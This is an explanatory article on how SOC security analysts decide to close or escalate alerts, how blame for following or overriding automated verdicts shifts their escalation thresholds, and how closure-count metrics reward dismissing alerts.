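# Blame and accountability when security analysts follow or override automated alert verdicts

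## How an alert is closed or escalated, and who signs the decision

Large companies, universities and government agencies have a team, called a security operations center (SOC), that monitors their computer networks for intruders. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from an American research nonprofit, describes the SOC as the focal point for detecting, analyzing and responding to security incidents. Software does most of the monitoring and raises far more alerts than a team could study closely, so analysts spend much of their day deciding which alerts point to a real attack. Often a program has already judged the alert. Analysts make these decisions knowing that somebody will have to answer for a wrong one. Few researchers have studied how that knowledge affects decisions inside SOCs, and much of the relevant evidence comes from experiments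 in other fields.

### From detector to closed ticket

Alerts come from detectors. Some detectors search network traffic for a signature, a fixed pattern that a known kind of attack leaves behind. Others use a machine learning model that learns what a system's logs normally look like, scores new activity by how far it departs from that, and raises an alert when the score is high. Both kinds of alert go to a SIEM (security information and event management system), the searchable store of logs and alerts where analysts do most of their work.

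A tier 1 analyst picks up the alert. *SAIBERSOC* (2020), a paper on testing SOCs with simulated attacks, describes the usual division of labor. Tier 1 sorts possible attacks from the rest, tier 2 decides how to contain an attack and recover from it, and tier 3 handles threats to business-critical systems. Beginners work in tier 1. In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process* (2025), Kersten, Beelen and colleagues observed five of them in a commercial SOC, all interns from a master's program who were about three months into the job.

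*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) includes a ticket from July 2026 that illustrates the work. For the study, two researchers worked as tier 1 analysts in a large university's SOC for about fourteen months. A computer on the university's network had contacted an address in the default format of a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that makes a machine inside a private network reachable from outside. Attackers use such tunnels to control computers they have broken into, but students also set them up. A signature detected the connection. If a learned model had detected it, the ticket would have included a score, and the analyst's work from there would have been much the same.

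To investigate an alert, the analyst checks the outside address with threat-intelligence services, searches the SIEM for the internal machine that contacted it, and traces that machine through address records to a device and then to a person. The analyst then reaches a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain. An investigation can be short. Kersten and colleagues planted ten simulated attacks among ordinary alerts in the commercial SOC and counted a median of four actions per investigation, and eight when the alert belonged to an attack.

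The analyst can then close the ticket as harmless, explaining why in a written report, or escalate it, passing it on as a possible attack. Closing an alert that was a real attack is a wrong closure, and passing on one that was harmless is a needless escalation. In an in-house SOC, the escalated alert usually goes to tier 2. A managed security provider, an outside company that monitors alerts for client organizations under contract, passes serious alerts on to the client. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 practitioners at seven SOCs, five of them run by such providers. One lead analyst explained that the provider monitors and notifies but has no authority to shut anything down; the client decides what to do about the incident. The tunnel ticket reads like an escalation of this kind, since the sender admits they could not confirm the cause of the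 traffic and asks the recipient to investigate.

### False alarms and benign triggers

Analysts must give a reason when they close a ticket. Microsoft's SIEM, Sentinel, requires them to choose one from a menu that separates "false positive", for faulty alert logic or faulty data, from "benign positive", for activity that was suspicious but expected. Expel, a managed security provider, makes much the same distinction in its list of closing reasons.

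Practitioners who spoke to Alahmadi and colleagues distinguished false alarms from benign triggers. A false alarm has no security event behind it. A benign trigger correctly detects legitimate activity that the organization has some reason to allow. One manager at a provider described many alerts about outdated versions of Java, which were all accurate, but the clients kept running the old versions. The analyst quoted in the paper's title said that 99% of the team's alarms were false positives, but the researchers concluded that most of those were benign triggers.

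In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analyzed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 from the SOC of a supercomputing center in Illinois. Benign triggers made up 49% of the alerts, failed attack attempts at least 27%, and alerts tied to successful attacks 0.01%. Parts of the center's network are open to outside researchers, so the proportions may be quite different at a bank or a hospital.

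It can be hard to say when an analyst has made an error, because a benign trigger is harmless only because of some fact outside the alert. The analyst has to know that fact, and often depends on someone else to pass it on. One interviewed practitioner recalled a surge of unusual network traffic that the networking team, who sat next to the SOC, could not explain. Someone had installed a new security tool without telling anyone. Escalating that alert would have been unnecessary, but it is hard to call that the analyst's mistake. Analysts at providers depend on what the client chooses to share, and in some government work they lack the clearance to see diagrams of the network they are guarding. Clients also do not always know what they want to be told. The manager with the Java alerts said that customers reviewing old tickets would reply that they sort of wanted to know about something and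 sort of didn't.

Closures have the opposite problem: even if an analyst has correctly closed an alert a hundred times, the next one could be an attack. The same manager had a client who sells a "drop table", presumably a piece of furniture. Each sale triggers the alert for SQL injection, an attack on databases, because "drop table" is also a database command. The SOC cannot switch the signature off, since a real injection would contain the same words.

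The SOC that Kersten and colleagues studied tells tier 1 analysts to dismiss failed attacks on internet-facing systems, along with false positives and harmless scans. This is a reasonable way to save attention, but it means analysts dismiss some hostile activity as harmless. Yang and colleagues found that the attacker in one break-in at the supercomputing center in November 2021 had tried several other machines the day before without success. An analyst who dismissed an alert about those first attempts would have been following a sensible policy, but an investigator reading the log afterwards might well call it a missed warning. Even with the full record, researchers can struggle to say who was right. Banstola and colleagues examined seven university tickets that an AI assistant had labelled malicious and the analyst had labelled benign, and classed six as judgment calls.

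### The eight cases

The software's verdict can come from the detector that raised the alert or from a second program that investigates it. The detector's alert already implies that something looks malicious. The second program, which some SOCs now add and which is often built on a large language model, may conclude that the alert is benign. An analyst follows the software by filing the same verdict and overrides it by filing a different one. If escalating counts as a verdict of malicious and closing as a verdict of benign, there are eight possible cases.

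| Software's verdict | Analyst's decision | The event | Result | Analyst error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Follows, escalates | Real attack | Correct escalation | No |
| Malicious | Follows, escalates | Harmless | Needless escalation | **Yes** |
| Malicious | Overrides, closes | Real attack | Wrong closure | **Yes** |
| Malicious | Overrides, closes | Harmless | Correct closure | No |
| Benign | Follows, closes | Real attack | Wrong closure | **Yes** |
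| Benign | Follows, closes | Harmless | Correct closure | No |
| Benign | Overrides, escalates | Real attack | Correct escalation | No |
| Benign | Overrides, escalates | Harmless | Needless escalation | **Yes** |

An analyst can wrongly close or escalate an alert by following the software's verdict or by overriding it. A wrong closure does the same damage to the organization in both cases, but the ticket shows either that the analyst accepted the software's wrong verdict or that the analyst set aside a correct warning.

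Real tickets are more complicated than the table shows. Software can also return "uncertain", which gives the analyst no verdict to follow or override. When an alert is escalated, tier 2 or the client makes the same choice again, but with the first analyst's opinion attached.

### Which errors come to light

The table also assumes that someone eventually learns what the event was. That is a safe assumption for needless escalations, because the person who receives one spends time on it, finds nothing, and knows who sent it. It is less safe for wrong closures, which look the same as correct ones when the analyst files them. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed alert may get no further review, so the attack behind it carries on undetected.

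The mistake surfaces only if somebody discovers the breach by another route, reconstructs what happened, and finds the old alert and the name on the ticket. At the supercomputing center, a SOC staff of nine received between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day, though from 2020 an automatic system handled some of them. An analyst who closed every alert in that dataset unread would have been wrong about roughly one in ten thousand. Eleven attacks succeeded during the period. Yang and colleagues found that the network alerts could not have revealed four of them, so those four left no mishandled network alert to trace. Investigations after an attack took 53 days on average.

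The same SOC, however, detected 66% of its successful attacks on the day they happened, which suggests that a wrong closure may come to light quickly. That percentage covers only attacks that someone found, so it leaves out undetected intrusions and any tickets analysts closed on them.

Errors that are easy to see usually do little harm. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners about language models. They describe missed attacks as far more harmful than false positives, which an analyst can review and discard. A supervisor who judges analysts by the mistakes that come to the supervisor's attention will therefore see many minor ones and very few serious ones until a breach exposes one.

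### The person who closes the ticket answers for it

The usual rule is that a human analyst must close the ticket and bears responsibility for the decision, Banstola and colleagues write, "regardless of whether AI provided incorrect information or not." In their SOC, the AI assistant could search logs and draft a report but could not close a ticket, and the final report was the one the analyst had signed.

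An analyst who will be held accountable for the software's mistakes has good reason to check its work. If checking takes longer than investigating by hand, the software saves no time.

A signature is useful only if the reasoning behind the decision is written down, and sometimes little of it is. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), a paper on using language models to grade SOC reports, includes an assessment of a report that closed an alert as a false positive. The detector had flagged specially crafted characters in the traffic. The report's justification was, in effect, that this posed no issue and that the traffic served business purposes. It didn't explain how such characters would appear in ordinary business traffic. If that closure later proved wrong, a reviewer could identify the person responsible from the ticket but would have almost no evidence of whether they had been careless.

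It is unclear how firm the rule is. Banstola and colleagues state it as a premise in their introduction and cite no contract, policy or legal case for it. Their assistant was also an unofficial research tool that analysts used at their own risk, which makes it easy to hold the analyst fully responsible. That position is harder to defend when an employer has bought the software and told everyone to use it. Some of the practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed assumed, when discussing how to plan the response to an attack, that final responsibility stays with people. But one chief information security officer (the executive in charge of an organization's security) asked who is responsible when a language model makes a mistake, and listed the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief and the vendor as candidates. The same executive was sure that a customer hit by ransomware would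 want somebody to be accountable.

Where the rule holds, the analyst who closes an alert is responsible for that decision and its consequences. If the analyst escalates the alert instead, the decision passes to tier 2 or the client, and whoever then closes the ticket signs for it.

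## How personal penalties change the point at which an analyst escalates

Analysts often finish an investigation unsure whether the alert was a real attack, and they still have to close it or escalate it. Each analyst therefore has, knowingly or not, an escalation threshold, which is the lowest probability of a real attack at which they escalate. Decision theory has a simple formula for where this threshold should be, based on how harmful it would be to close a real attack or escalate a false alarm. These errors have different consequences for an organization and its analysts, so the formula gives them different thresholds.

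### The threshold formula

Let p be the probability that an alert is a real attack, E the cost of a needless escalation and L the cost of a wrong closure. Correct decisions cost nothing. An analyst who escalates is wrong with probability 1 − p, so escalating has an expected cost of (1 − p)E. Closing has an expected cost of pL. Escalating is cheaper when pL exceeds (1 − p)E, which rearranges to

p > E / (E + L)

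Suppose a needless escalation wastes $200 of staff time and a wrong closure costs $50,000 on average. The organization's threshold is then 200/50,200, or about 0.4%, so its analysts should escalate any alert with more than about a 1 in 250 chance of being real.

That threshold is low, but most alerts would still fall below it. At the Illinois supercomputing center, about one network alert in 10,000 was tied to a successful attack, so an analyst would need evidence that made an attack about forty times as likely as average before escalation was worthwhile.

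Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, applied the formula to security alerts. They assumed that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 1/11, or 9.1%. They trained two standard classifiers on UNSW-NB15, a public benchmark of labelled network traffic, and compared several escalation rules. With the simpler classifier, escalating at a score of 50% missed 23,693 attacks and raised 12,959 false alarms. Escalating at 9.1%, after adjusting the scores to better match real frequencies, missed 2,286 attacks and raised 20,396 false alarms. A 70% rule, their stand-in for analysts who escalate only when the score looks high, missed 32,490 attacks.

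A fixed rule, not an analyst, made every decision in the experiment, and Chowdhury and Tanvir left a planned study with 40 participants for later. The benchmark contains tens of thousands of attacks, so a lower threshold catches many attacks for each extra false alarm. It would not do so in a SOC where real attacks are rare. Their formula also uses the organization's costs, and an analyst may be weighing quite different ones.

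### The analyst's own costs

For the analyst, who doesn't pay the $50,000, L is the penalty for a wrong closure multiplied by the chance that somebody discovers the error and traces it to the analyst. E is the trouble of writing up the escalation, the recipient's annoyance and, in a SOC with ticket targets, a worse score.

The formula depends only on the ratio of L to E, so the analyst's penalties can be in any unit. Suppose the penalty for a needless escalation, E, is 1. On a normal day the penalty for a wrong closure is 100 and the chance of discovery is 5%, so L is 5 and the threshold is 1/6, or 16.7%. With this threshold, the analyst dismisses far too many alerts. For example, if an alert has a 5% chance of being real, closing it costs the organization an expected $2,500 and escalating it costs $190. But the analyst's expected penalty is 0.25 for closing it and 0.95 for escalating it,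 so the analyst closes it.

After a breach, when managers are rereading old tickets, the penalty might rise to 1,000 and the chance of discovery to 50%. L is then 500, and the analyst's threshold drops to 0.2%, half the organization's. The analyst now escalates alerts that the organization would rather they closed. If most of the queue consists of very unlikely attacks, many tickets can fall between 0.2% and 0.4%.

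For the two thresholds to match, the analyst's L would have to be 250 times E. Better detection of errors would not be enough, because even if every wrong closure were discovered, the normal-day penalty of 100 would give a threshold of 1.0%. With a 5% chance of discovery, the penalty would have to be 5,000. The organization could also keep the penalty at 100 and cut E to 0.02, so that needless escalations have almost no consequences for the analyst.

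Professional tennis provides some evidence that people shift their thresholds when their errors become easier to expose. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a line call, and a camera system called Hawk-Eye showed the whole stadium where the ball had landed. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) compared officials' initial calls in 698 matches with and without this review. A mistaken "out" call is awkward to correct because it has already stopped the rally, and the umpire must decide whether to replay the point. To correct a mistaken "in" call, the umpire usually just awards the point.

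When their calls could be reviewed, officials called more close balls "in". Mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%, for balls landing up to 20 mm outside the line, while mistaken "out" calls fell by an estimated 4.1 points for balls landing up to 20 mm inside it. Almog and colleagues found no clear change in overall accuracy within 100 mm of the line, so the officials had mostly exchanged one kind of error for another.

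Officials shifted toward mistaken "in" calls, even though review corrected 33.8% of those and only 21.6% of mistaken "out" calls. The chance of exposure therefore can't explain the direction of the shift. The shift fits the formula only if officials found an exposed "out" error considerably more unpleasant than an exposed "in" error.

This evidence is limited because tournaments were not randomly assigned to use review. When Almog and colleagues compared only events they had observed both with and without review, the estimated shift shrank by almost a third and was no longer statistically significant. Line judges also decide in an instant and learn the machine's verdict only afterwards, while analysts have minutes and often see the verdict first.

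### When the penalty depends on the verdict

So far we have assumed that the penalty for a wrong closure is the same whatever the software's verdict. In practice the penalty may differ, because the ticket records whether the analyst followed or overrode the software. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that observers take the machine's verdict into account when they assign blame. *Explainability matters* (2025), a legal analysis of liability for AI in healthcare, observes that following the machine's recommendation looks like the safer way for a practitioner to limit liability.

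Suppose overriding a "malicious" verdict triples the normal-day L, from 5 to 15. The threshold then falls from 16.7% to 6.3%. If a "benign" verdict protects the analyst from some blame and halves L to 2.5, the threshold rises to 28.6%. The table applies these illustrative thresholds to three alerts.

| Whose costs | E | L | Threshold | Alert at 0.3% | Alert at 10% | Alert at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
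| Organization | $200 | $50,000 | 0.4% | Close | Escalate | Escalate |
| Analyst, normal day | 1 | 5 | 16.7% | Close | Close | Escalate |
| Analyst, after a breach | 1 | 500 | 0.2% | Escalate | Escalate | Escalate |
| Analyst, overriding "malicious" is costly | 1 | 15 | 6.3% | Close | Escalate | Escalate |
| Analyst, "benign" gives cover | 1 | 2.5 | 28.6% | Close | Close | Close |

The percentages above the last three columns are the analyst's estimates after taking the verdict into account. It is reasonable for an analyst to become more suspicious when reliable software returns "malicious". The penalty has a separate effect. Two analysts who both see a 10% chance that an alert is malicious will treat it differently if closing it would mean overriding the software for one and following it for the other.

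*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) gives the general theory. In its model, a person with some private evidence sees a machine's recommendation and chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The paper's examples are mostly judges and doctors. In a SOC, escalating is the safe action and closing the alert is the risky one. Without a recommendation, the model's threshold is the one derived above. The model then adds an extra loss for the person when they go against the machine's advice and are wrong.

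If D is that extra loss when an analyst closes a real attack that the software marked malicious, the threshold for "malicious" verdicts becomes E/(E + L + D). With a D of 10, this is the 6.3% in the table. If F is the extra loss when an analyst escalates a harmless alert marked benign, the threshold for "benign" verdicts becomes (E + F)/(E + L + F). With an F of 1, this is 28.6%, the same as when L was halved. A "benign" verdict can therefore encourage closure either because analysts are excused for missing attacks or because they are embarrassed when they escalate needlessly, and their decisions would look the same in both cases.

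McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger extra penalty makes people follow the machine more often, and that the organization never gains from this. It generally loses, because people make less use of what they know and the machine doesn't. In some cases the organization would do better to show no recommendation. The penalty affects hard decisions most. It has no influence on someone who is certain what an alert is, because they run no risk of an error.

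Those proofs assume that the person otherwise shares the organization's costs, but the normal-day analyst in the example does not. That analyst already dismisses too many alerts, and a heavy penalty for overriding a "malicious" verdict lowers the threshold for escalating from 16.7% to 6.3%, closer to the organization's 0.4%. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that extra obedience can improve decisions in such cases. Protection from blame for following a "benign" verdict raises the threshold, so the analyst dismisses even more alerts.

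They also consider a penalty that applies to every override, right or wrong. An example would be a form analysts must fill in before closing an alert marked malicious. If the form is as much trouble as a needless escalation, the threshold for escalating those alerts falls to zero, and the analyst escalates any of them with even a slight chance of being real.

One remedy in the paper is to have the machine withhold its recommendation when it is least certain. With a suitably designed "don't know" option, decisions can always be at least as good as those the person or the machine would make alone, provided nobody is penalized more for errors made after a "don't know". SOC software that returns "uncertain" might work this way, although a manager could still ask why an analyst closed an alert that the software couldn't clear.

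McLaughlin and Spiess do not test their model on data, and they show that it doesn't require punishment. People would behave the same way if they treated the machine's advice as a reference point and felt losses from that point more strongly than gains. Evidence that people follow a machine too much is therefore not enough to show that they fear blame.

### Recommendations to bail judges in Kentucky

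In most workplaces, a machine's prediction and its recommendation arrive together, so it is hard to tell whether people respond to the information or to the incentives. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found an exception in Kentucky's courts. After an arrest, a court officer scored the defendant from 0 to 24 on a checklist that predicted whether they would be rearrested or fail to appear in court. The officer then phoned a judge, who could be told whether the risk was low, moderate or high and who decided within minutes whether to require money for release.

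In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk, meaning a score below 14. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the scoring method stayed the same. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

If recommendations matter only as information, the law should have changed nothing, because judges could already hear the risk level. But if a recommendation reduces the judge's personal penalty for a mistaken release, releases without money bail should have increased. As with the "benign" verdict in the worked example, L would fall and the judge would tolerate more risk before choosing the cautious option.

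Albright analyzed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The law raised that rate by about 15 percentage points relative to the trend for high-risk defendants. Judges still overrode the recommendation in about half of the cases.

Defendants just on either side of the cutoff are easier to compare, since someone with a score of 13 is much like someone with a score of 14. After the law, being rated moderate risk (13) rather than high risk (14) raised the chance of release without money bail by 12.7 percentage points. The "moderate" label had already made a difference of 6.5 points before the law, which leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation. For comparison, the rate of release without money bail was 16% among defendants with a score of 14.

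The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the increase could have come from judges hearing it for the first time. Albright checked this at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The label's effect there was already 80% as large before the law as after it, which suggests that judges had been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. Correcting for the other 20% leaves an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30–40%. Releases also rose by about 15 points among people arrested for misdemeanors who had no risk factors, and judges would have learned little about them from a "low risk" label.

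This is good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without adding information about the case. It is weaker evidence that blame was the reason. Albright did not measure how exposed to blame the judges felt, and relies on anecdotes for that part of the argument, such as New York judges who said in court that the law had forced them to release people. The Kentucky recommendation also came from the legislature, so judges may have taken it as guidance on how lenient the state wanted them to be. In April 2025 Albright wrote that the results were consistent with recommendations reducing judges' liability. In the current abstract, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Albright describes them more cautiously as consistent with recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions".

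*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examines bail judges facing competitive partisan elections, whose situation is closer to that of an analyst after a breach. Just before a vote, judges up for reelection became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed, so the extra caution did little for public safety. The formula predicts this pattern if judges expect more punishment for a bad release near an election than after it.

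Overriding machines more often would not necessarily improve decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* found that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and they seemed to use private information more and overreact less to highly visible events. A penalty for overriding does harm only when it discourages people who know something the machine doesn't. Security analysts sometimes do, for example when a colleague has told them about a new security tool, but these studies can't show how often.

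### What would contradict the model

None of this field evidence comes from security analysts, and the formula assumes they know p, which they don't. Chowdhury and Tanvir point out that detector scores, which may look like probabilities, often don't match the real frequency of attacks. Nobody can tell by reading an alert whether its p is 0.2% or 0.4%. The formula is therefore more useful for predicting which way decisions will move than for predicting the point at which an analyst will escalate.

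An analyst can also change p by investigating further. Someone who fears a wrong closure may spend another ten minutes on the alert instead of escalating it. The extra time reduces both wrong closures and needless escalations, whereas a lower threshold reduces wrong closures but increases needless escalations.

Analysts also rarely know how likely a wrong closure is to be discovered, or whether the penalty would be a quiet conversation or the loss of their job. The formula still works if L is whatever the analyst believes it to be, but then almost any pattern of decisions will fit some set of assumed penalties. Testing the formula fairly would require measuring those beliefs separately, or changing the penalties and observing what analysts do.

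Professional pride can also lower the threshold. Suppose the normal-day analyst would mind missing an attack as much as making 20 needless escalations, whether or not anyone found out. L rises from 5 to 25 and the threshold falls from 16.7% to 3.8%, with no change in punishment. Fatigue can raise the threshold. If writing up an escalation feels twice as burdensome at the end of a night shift, E doubles and, with L at 5, the threshold rises to 28.6%. A tired analyst may also misjudge p.

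Even when blame is not a factor, people may follow a machine just because checking it takes effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) presents a model in which a person accepts the machine's answer whenever the likely gain in accuracy from solving the problem alone isn't worth the effort. Such a person may defer even when they would have been more accurate than the machine.

An experiment could separate the effects of effort and blame. Researchers would give analysts finished investigations, so that checking took no extra work, and ask them to estimate the probability that each alert was malicious and decide whether to escalate it. Some analysts would see a "malicious" verdict and others a "benign" one, and only half would have their names on the tickets. If blame matters, analysts who give the same probability should follow the software more often when they are named. If naming them makes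 no difference, even though they believe somebody will trace their errors, that would be evidence against the idea that blame depends on the verdict.

A working SOC could run a simpler test by announcing that it will re-examine a random sample of closed tickets. This makes a wrongly closed alert more likely to be discovered, so analysts who believe the announcement should escalate more of the same kinds of alerts, and the extra escalations should mostly be alerts with weak evidence. A fall in escalations would contradict the model. If analysts instead caught more attacks without escalating more harmless alerts, the audit would have made them investigate better, which a shift in the threshold could not explain.

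## How closure counts and time targets reward dismissal

Closure metrics measure an analyst's performance by how many tickets they close and how long those tickets take. Managers can look up these figures easily, but an analyst can score well with wrong verdicts, and one of the quickest ways to improve the score is to close alerts without really looking at them.

Such measures seem to be common, though most of the evidence comes from companies that sell to SOCs. Rapid7's *2022 planning metrics that matter and curtailing the cobra effect* (2022) lists the number of issues closed and the mean time to close them as the most common SOC metrics. ITWeb's *Addressing the 57% blind spot* (2026) describes a survey by the security company Kaspersky in which organizations judged their SOCs mostly by how quickly they detected and responded to threats and treated false positive rates as secondary. According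 to Cyberrey's *From alert-driven SOCs to intelligence-driven security operations* (2026), most SOCs judge themselves by counting incidents.

### One suspicious alert, three measures

Suppose an analyst works an eight-hour shift in which ordinary alerts take 20 minutes each and turn out to be harmless. One alert looks odd. Investigating it properly would take two hours and uncover a real attack, but the analyst could instead close it as a false positive after two minutes. The table shows the analyst's figures at the end of the shift.

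| Measure | Investigates for two hours, finds the attack | Closes as a false positive after two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets closed | 19 | 24 |
| Mean time to close | 25 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Mean time spent on false positives | 20 minutes | 19 minutes |

Wrongly closing the ticket improves all three measures. The analyst closes more tickets because two hours is enough time for six ordinary alerts. The mean time to close falls because the average no longer includes one very long ticket. The third measure improves because the missed attack counts as a false positive that the analyst recognized in two minutes.

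If the two-hour investigation had shown that the alert was harmless, the mean time spent on false positives would have risen to 25 minutes. An analyst who checks carefully therefore gets a worse score than one who guesses. Escalating takes time even when it is the right decision, so a closure metric leads analysts to require more evidence before they escalate. When analysts respond by closing alerts with little or no investigation, it is called reflexive dismissal.

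How these measures affect analysts depends largely on what the SOC counts as closed. If an escalated ticket leaves the analyst's queue and counts as closed, the fastest option may be to escalate everything that looks difficult. Analysts can also improve their figures without wrongly dismissing anything, by picking easy tickets and leaving hard ones to colleagues.

### Closure counts on management dashboards

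Reporting tools can calculate these figures for managers. ServiceNow's *Security Operations Efficiency dashboard* (2026) documents one that lets SOC managers measure the performance of individual team members. The tool's "Analyst Efficiency" tab includes closed incidents per analyst and the average number of days to resolve them, and managers can break down the totals by analyst. A second tab includes the average time analysts spend investigating false positives.

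For that last figure, the software counts an incident as a false positive if its closing code is "False positive" or "Invalid vulnerability". It calculates the percentage of true positives from the same codes. A real attack that an analyst closes as a false positive therefore counts as one in these statistics unless somebody later corrects the ticket.

One measure on the dashboard, by contrast, gives analysts no credit for dismissing alerts. It adds up the risk scores of all the incidents an analyst has closed, then subtracts the scores of those closed as false positives. An analyst judged only on this total would gain by finding real attacks or by labelling harmless alerts as real.

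The documentation shows that per-analyst closure figures are a standard feature of the product, but not how many managers set targets for them or base anyone's pay on them. The incentive to dismiss alerts should be strongest where managers do. *Going beyond traditional metrics* (2021), by the security company NVISO, warns of a conflict of interest when the figures affect bonuses or promotions, because hitting an arbitrary target may then pay better than improving the SOC.

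### The NCSC's warning

Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), criticized counting processed tickets and timing how quickly analysts close them in an April 2026 blog post, *Could your choice of metrics be harming your SOC?* He argued that these measures encourage staff to dismiss alerts as false positives instead of investigating them. As Help Net Security's *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead* explains, organizations use these measures for IT service desks. At a service desk, closing a ticket quickly usually means that somebody's problem is solved.

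Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC* quotes Chismon on analysts who call themselves "ticket monkeys". Chismon says they are "measured on clicking 'false positives' as quickly as possible" and then shamed for missing real attacks. Closing alerts quickly improves these analysts' scores every day, but they take the blame on the rare occasion when a closed alert turns out to have been an attack.

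Chismon would judge a SOC by whether it detects and responds to attacks in time. A manager might still monitor ticket numbers from week to week to see how the service is doing, but shouldn't report them outside the SOC, or arguably even to the analysts. That may be hard in practice, because analysts who know that their manager can see a count beside their names will probably guess that it matters.

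For the analysts themselves, Chismon suggests measures of expertise, such as training completed, threat reports read and acted on, and how well they have documented the organization's systems. Analysts could game some of these too, for instance by skimming reports, but dismissing an alert wouldn't improve their scores.

In *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout* (2015), Sundaramurthy, Bardas and colleagues drew on six months of fieldwork inside a corporate SOC. They attributed burnout to several vicious circles, with metrics among the factors. Their follow-up, *Turning Contradictions into Innovations* (2016), emphasized conflicts between the goals of different people in a SOC.

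Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019), in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, interviewed 18 analysts and managers and found that the two groups disagreed most about evaluation metrics, tool functionality, and the speed of response and level of automation. The researchers concluded that incident counts and average response times are poor measures of success because incidents differ so much in severity. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited partly through people they already knew.

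### Eleven student analysts

In *Mismatched SOCs*, Gwavava and Morin (2025) compared analysts' metrics with their manager's opinion of them at one university's student-run SOC. Eleven part-time students worked in tier 1, and two full-time analysts, one of whom was the SOC manager, worked in tier 2.

Gwavava and Morin interviewed the manager and the university's chief information security officer for about an hour each. They used the answers to define nine goals for analysts, including diligence, technical proficiency, helping colleagues and openness to feedback. The manager then rated every student on each goal, from −2 to 2.

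They also ranked the students on four metrics: mean time from opening a ticket to closing it, number of tickets closed, tickets weighted by severity, and average time spent on false positives. They added the four ranks to get each student's overall position. The table combines the two time metrics under "speed" because both put the students in the same order.

| Analyst | Speed | Tickets closed | Severity | Overall on metrics | Manager's ranking |
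|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 (tied) | 5 |
| F | 3 | 4 | 7 | 2 (tied) | 9 |
| D | 8 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| K | 1 | 8 | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| G | 2 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 11 |
| E | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| C | 11 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| I | 9 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 2 |
| J | 10 | 9 | 8 | 11 | 4 |

Analyst H came first in both the metrics ranking and the manager's ranking, but the two rankings otherwise have little in common. Analyst F tied for second on the metrics but was ranked ninth by the manager, while analyst B was tenth on the metrics and second on the manager's list. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, is about −0.12 (calculated here from the published ranks, some of which are tied). With only eleven people, that is compatible with a moderate correlation in either direction.

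The separate correlations for each metric suggest where the mismatch comes from. The correlation is about 0.2 for tickets closed and 0.3 for severity, but −0.5 for speed, so the manager tended to prefer the slower students. None of these figures is statistically significant in such a small group. Speed also counts twice in the overall position, since two of the four metrics measure it.

Analyst K was the fastest, but handled few tickets and fewer severe ones. Gwavava and Morin suggest that K may have been choosing easy tickets. Analyst D closed the most tickets and handled the most severe cases, but ranked eighth for speed, probably because severe alerts take longer to investigate.

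Gwavava and Morin conclude that analysts in this SOC appear to have an incentive to neglect its goals to get better scores. The mismatch makes that plausible, but they did not test whether the metrics changed how the students worked. The manager also didn't rate whether verdicts were correct. Analyst B may have been slow because B investigated carefully, or may have been a willing learner who was still slow at the job.

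Neither the study nor the interviews by Kokulu and colleagues measured missed attacks, so the claim that closure targets make analysts miss attacks rests on reasoning about incentives and on what practitioners report. Reflexive dismissal also has other explanations. Cyberrey points out that people stop looking closely when harmless activity triggers the same rule every week, which could happen in a SOC with no targets. A direct test would plant the same simulated attacks in the queues of two groups of analysts, give only one group a closure target, and count how many attacks each group dismissed.

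### Why managers want the numbers

A manager needs to know how many alerts arrive and how long they take in order to decide how many analysts to put on each shift. A managed security provider that promises clients a response within a set time has to record whether it meets that time.

The head of one provider's SOC, writing for the Cloud Security Alliance in 2025, recommends measuring how long analysts take to look at an alert, decide whether it is malicious and act on it. The article uses Kingman's equation, a standard formula for waiting times, to monitor capacity. For a single analyst, and assuming a typical amount of irregularity in the work, the equation reduces to

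average wait = handling time × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the analyst's time that incoming alerts take up.

Suppose 24 alerts arrive in an eight-hour shift and an analyst spends 14 minutes on each. The analyst is busy 70% of the time, and an alert waits about 33 minutes before anyone looks at it. If the analyst takes more care and spends 18 minutes on each alert, they are busy 90% of the time and the wait grows to 162 minutes, which leaves a real attacker undisturbed for about two more hours. Slow closure can therefore do serious harm, and a manager who pushes analysts to work faster may be trying to prevent it.

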